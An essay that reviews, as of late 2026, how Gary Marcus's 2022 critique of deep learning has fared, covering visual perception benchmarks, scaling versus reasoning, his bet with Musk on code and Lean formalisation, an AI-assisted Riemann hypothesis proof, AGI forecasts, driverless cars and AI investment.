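In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but only 85.8% on average when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers built the test from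 questions that at least one recent model had already got wrong, so it probably overstates everyday error rates. It still measures reliability, which Marcus cared about most, and the models' reliability lagged behind their ability.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests that counting is a particular weakness. The eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added all failed the same 62% of counting items in each of three runs. Failures shared by every model are more likely to reflect a common limitation than one company's poor training.

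The closest parallel to Gato's captions comes from questions about what is going on in a picture. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), people answered 93.1% of the 522 tasks correctly, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6%. Guo and colleagues sorted more than 8,000 failed answers by cause and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to faulty reasoning. In a fifth of the failures, the model had mistaken an object, a person or someone's role. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, one of the companies behind the test, shows people standing around an aircraft in a hangar. The aircraft's open access panels indicate that they are crew preparing it. Unlike Gato, which invented people, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 saw the people who were there, but each took them for visitors on all three attempts.

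The gap changes from model to model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, scored 30.0% on the same tasks. People also do not do better on every task. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about which objects were nearer or further left, compared with 87.2% for people, although the model and the people were given different selections of questions.

### Was it scale?

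The model that won Alexander's bet was different in kind from DALL-E 2, although he had predicted one that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different." DALL-E 2 made pictures by removing noise, a method called diffusion. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) classes OpenAI's GPT-Image models as autoregressive, meaning they build a picture token by token, much as GPT-3 wrote text. FLUX.2 uses a third method, rectified flow, which learns a more direct route from noise to picture than older diffusion models took.

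Companies also began training models to reason at length before answering, and connected them to tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a request before producing the final image.

A clean test of scale would enlarge one design and change nothing else. The closest example comes from Hu and colleagues' results for small open models. The image model Sana scored 1.2% with 0.6 billion parameters and 1.0% with 4.8 billion, so an eightfold increase in size did not improve its score on these prompts. But this is weak evidence against scaling, because both versions failed nearly everything and a test that hard cannot detect small improvements.

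The evidence that reasoning helped is much better. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it, and the strict score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% with the image model unchanged. The score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that require a calculation first, like the dice, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial prompts. Much of the apparent inability to draw was evidently a failure to work out what to draw, except on prompts involving space and perspective.

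Marcus sees this history as a vindication. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he argued that pure scaling had failed and that companies had turned to reasoning time as "a new thing to try to scale". He expected this to work mainly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers and so generate endless training data. The picture tests support his view to some extent, since Guo and colleagues found that more reasoning and tools brought only modest gains. After the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, he wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that researchers were finally starting to agree with him, and he called for neurosymbolic AI and world models.

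Marcus's critics can answer that the newer models still use deep learning. Alexander argued in 2025 that the models had moved from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that people call the deepest ones "real understanding". Reasoning training adjusts the same kind of network, and an autoregressive image model is closer to GPT-3 than DALL-E 2 was. De Freitas's 2022 list also included more than size, so the failure of pure scaling would not refute what he wrote.

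Both readings are partly right because they concern different claims. Nobody has shown that size alone fixed the 2022 errors, and the public evidence suggests that it did not. But the Scientific American essay criticised deep learning in general, and the fixes came largely from within deep learning. Tools are harder to classify, because a program is made of the explicit symbols Marcus had wanted. When Hu and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra draw by writing code, it scored 40.5%, well above any image model working alone, though its pictures were less attractive. Marcus could fairly call that a hybrid, but a critic could reply that a neural network wrote the program. The code seems to have added little, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% when it drew with code and 33.0% when it only rewrote the prompt and left the drawing to GPT-Image-2.5.

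## How have the essay's forecasts fared?

Nobody can yet settle Marcus's forecast that human-level AI is "likely decades away", meaning 2042 or later. But a week before the essay, he had offered Elon Musk a more precise test with a nearer date, and the evidence up to December 2026 is enough to score it provisionally.

### The bet with Musk

In his open letter, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do most of five things:

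- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without merely gluing together existing libraries
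- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer in a Fortune article, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but Musk did not accept it.

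In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. He called this a clarification, and it fits his original reasoning that one or two successes would not show general intelligence, but it also makes the bet harder for him to lose. It is unclear what counts as one system when a company runs thousands of copies of a model together with other software.

The novel is probably within reach. *2025 in AI predictions*, which graded forecasts at the end of that year, judged that AI could "perhaps" pass a similar reading task. Films are harder to judge. Guo and colleagues found that models still often misread what is going on in a picture, but a film also has dialogue, which reveals much of the plot.

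Cooking is much further off. In Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks says that no humanoid robot in use is "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, does not expect robots to do even simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed until 2027.

### Ten thousand lines of code

AI systems passed 10,000 lines of code long ago. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes how 30,000 Claude agents turned a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into 130,000 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, within a week. But the agents could use Lean to tell exactly when a proof was wrong, and there is no equivalent check for ordinary software, which can run without errors and still do something its user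 never wanted.

The evidence on ordinary software is more mixed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* noted that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, though "not perfectly". In early 2026, on 19 programming tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Later models are stronger, but the gap between 14 and four shows how much depends on the word "reliably", for which Marcus set no threshold.

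Whether code is "bug-free" is even harder to judge, because testing can find bugs but seldom prove that none are left. Most human programmers would also fail Marcus's condition if it were read literally. A prediction market based on this task asks, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*. Its creator added "reasonably" because they considered the original wording "silly" and "untestable". In July 2025, traders put the chance of success at 80%.

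### Turning proofs into Lean

AI has come closest to meeting the last condition, although Marcus thought it was one of the two that required the most expertise. In September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising a more modern proof, conceded in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic had finished first. The formal proof is 13 million lines of Lean, according to Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). It took eleven days and six billion tokens of output, according to *AIProver* (2026).

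Ordinary papers provide more useful evidence than one famous theorem, which isn't an arbitrary proof. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 20 papers on mathematical optimisation through a system of cooperating agents. Lean accepted all 20 results. Four human experts compared the Lean statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 (95.7%) faithful. The 21 failures were spread over seven papers, so 13 of the 20 papers would pass if every statement had to be faithful.

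Those failures show that Lean can check whether a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not whether that statement means what the mathematician wrote. After repeated failures, the agents were allowed to add an assumption that seemed to be missing. Sometimes the paper did imply it, but in one of the bad cases the agents assumed key facts that they were supposed to prove.

The meaning of "arbitrary" is also open to dispute. Bai and colleagues stayed within one field and first built a library of its background results. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalised the main theorems of seven research papers, most of them in theoretical computer science, and found a gap in one published proof. No system can convert a proof that doesn't work, so finding the gap ought to count as a success.

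Even "convert" has more than one meaning. For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's code with the published papers. The final theorem was the right one, but some intermediate results covered narrower cases or used different definitions. A strict judge could say that the model wrote a new proof along the same lines rather than converting the published one.

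In December 2024 Marcus made a further bet, with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The ten tasks listed by Marcus and Brundage (2024) include the code and proof tasks in almost the same words. On 2 September 2026, two days before the Fermat announcement, Marcus wrote that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That was harsh even then, since the textbook and the seven papers had already appeared, and it holds only if "arbitrary" means any proof at all. A strict judge might credit AI with none of the tasks, while a lenient one might credit it with the novel, the code and the proofs, which would be enough to beat Marcus if one system could do all three.

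### From arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus wrote in Scientific American that GPT-3 "struggles with basic arithmetic". Four and a half years later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected on this model by at most roughly √n. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the next day a group of mathematicians used several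 independent checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

A week earlier, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described how models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize.

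Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it brought AGI much closer. He gave three main reasons. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof relied on the proof assistant Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Other fields have nothing comparable, so he expected little of the success to carry over. He compared the achievement to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which changed little else.

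Marcus is partly right about human guidance. In a letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes choosing the approach and working out a simpler "toy" case with Claude. But he also writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and credits it with a crucial suggestion that would astonish other mathematicians. A student who did the same under supervision would get much of the credit.

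Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof. Alpöge's letter mentions new ideas, though Williams cautions that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet how useful those ideas will be elsewhere.

The comparison with Deep Blue seems weak, because that machine could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that people also use to write software and documents. Marcus has a better argument in Lean, which is made of explicit symbols and rules. A neural network working with it is close to the hybrid he has long recommended. He also says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields.

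His opponents mostly accept the point about checking but draw the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. Patel argues that AI research suits such methods even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes a model better or cheaper to train, which it can measure. If so, the skill need not carry over directly to contracts or tax returns, as long as it produces better AI, which might then learn to do them.

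There is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Patel cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. According to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic's researchers still choose most of the questions, and Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions of its own.

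Scott Aaronson, who tested DALL-E 2 with Marcus in 2022, complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) about people who say after each advance that nobody ever doubted it and then name another task as the real test. He didn't name Marcus. The complaint doesn't fit the Musk bet, whose tasks have barely changed since 2022, but it fits the essay better, since Marcus gave arithmetic there as an example of how unreliable AI systems still were.

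### When do people expect AGI now?

Forecasts have changed a lot and differ by more than a decade. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

Two weeks later Patel brought together Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Some people say that AGI has already arrived. Marcus rejects that claim in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* because high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world.

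These dates refer to different things. Full automation of work is arguably a higher bar than the AI Marcus described in the essay, which only had to understand articles and videos and cope with unexpected obstacles. Even so, the most cautious date here is 2040, less than two decades after the essay. That makes "likely decades away" look too long, though it doesn't refute it.

Forecasters have a poor record on AI, predicting advances both too early and too late. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, but it wasn't. A week before Alpöge's announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still that the Riemann hypothesis would remain unsolved until 2035.

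Marcus's latest forecast is much narrower than the essay's. In early December 2026 he told an audience in Dubai that his main prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. That prediction could prove correct even if the essay's "decades" turns out to be wrong.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists Marcus in its references as one of many co-authors of *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score measures progress by giving up to ten points for each of ten abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

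A straight line through those two scores would reach 100% around the start of 2029, but it would be a bad forecast. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the Riemann proof could not raise the score, and both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights make such a gap look small. A system that retains nothing from one session to the next may not be generally intelligent, however well it does on everything else, so the score may overstate how close the models are.

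### Driverless cars, radiology and agents

Marcus thought the Tesla failed to slow for the worker with the stop sign because it had only encountered people and stop signs separately. That is plausible, but a single incident can't confirm it. A Tesla on Autopilot also needed a person to supervise it, so it was never a driverless car. His claim that companies had "never delivered" driverless cars was too strong even in 2022, because Waymo had offered the public rides without a driver around Phoenix since October 2020. The industry then retreated for a while, and Marcus cited the closure of the developer Argo in 2023 slides. But by spring 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. It still operates only in areas it has prepared for, which limits surprises. Marcus also guaranteed Musk that Tesla would not ship a car in 2022 or 2023 that could drive itself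 anywhere, and he was right.

In radiology his doubts have held up better. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades as missed the prediction that radiologists would become obsolete, but that shows only that they still have jobs. By 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised several hundred AI products for radiology. Most of these help a doctor with a particular task, such as flagging a possible stroke, and companies have not automated the whole job.

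Digital agents have changed most, though they are not yet all-purpose. In 2022 there were hardly any to buy, and now they write software for days at a time. They are less impressive at unfamiliar tasks. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude first finished the children's video game Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Even Patel, who has every reason to rate the models highly, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can take over all white-collar work. He says their weak ability to learn on the job holds the models back.

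### Has the money dried up?

Marcus warned that investment would dry up if AI stayed unreliable, and that a "winter of deflated expectations" was likely. Instead, investment grew for more than four years. By August 2026, Patel and the industry analyst Dylan Patel expected total capital spending on AI to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade (Patel, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*).

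In November 2026, the market fell. Marcus (2026) reported in *The great Generative AI unraveling* on 13 November that, over six months, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 29%, in the software company Oracle 35%, and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54%. He said Anthropic's perceived value had dropped 25% in a matter of weeks. He also quoted a Bloomberg report that described banks dumping AI loans and bond buyers refusing to lend more. Marcus thought the bubble was popping, but admitted that inflated valuations had "persisted a *lot* longer than I expected".

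Falling share prices do not necessarily mean that investment is drying up. Anthropic was still hoping to go public at about $1.5 trillion, by Marcus's estimate, and the Bloomberg report implied that borrowing would become more expensive rather than impossible.

In the essay, Marcus expected unreliable products to drive investors away. In November he mentioned studies in which companies got no return on their AI spending, but he said the triggers were an election result and the replacement of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by an interim one. Nvidia had financed many of its own customers, and Marcus thought it might now become more cautious.

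Expectations of the technology itself have not fallen either. Patel brought his forecast forward on the day Marcus announced the unravelling, and the Riemann proof came a week later. Marcus noted that the proof hardly changed Anthropic's valuation, and took this as a sign that investors cared about profits and saw few in pure mathematics. In Dubai he said that a crash might do some good by giving other approaches a chance, because venture capital had confined AI research to large language models for five years.
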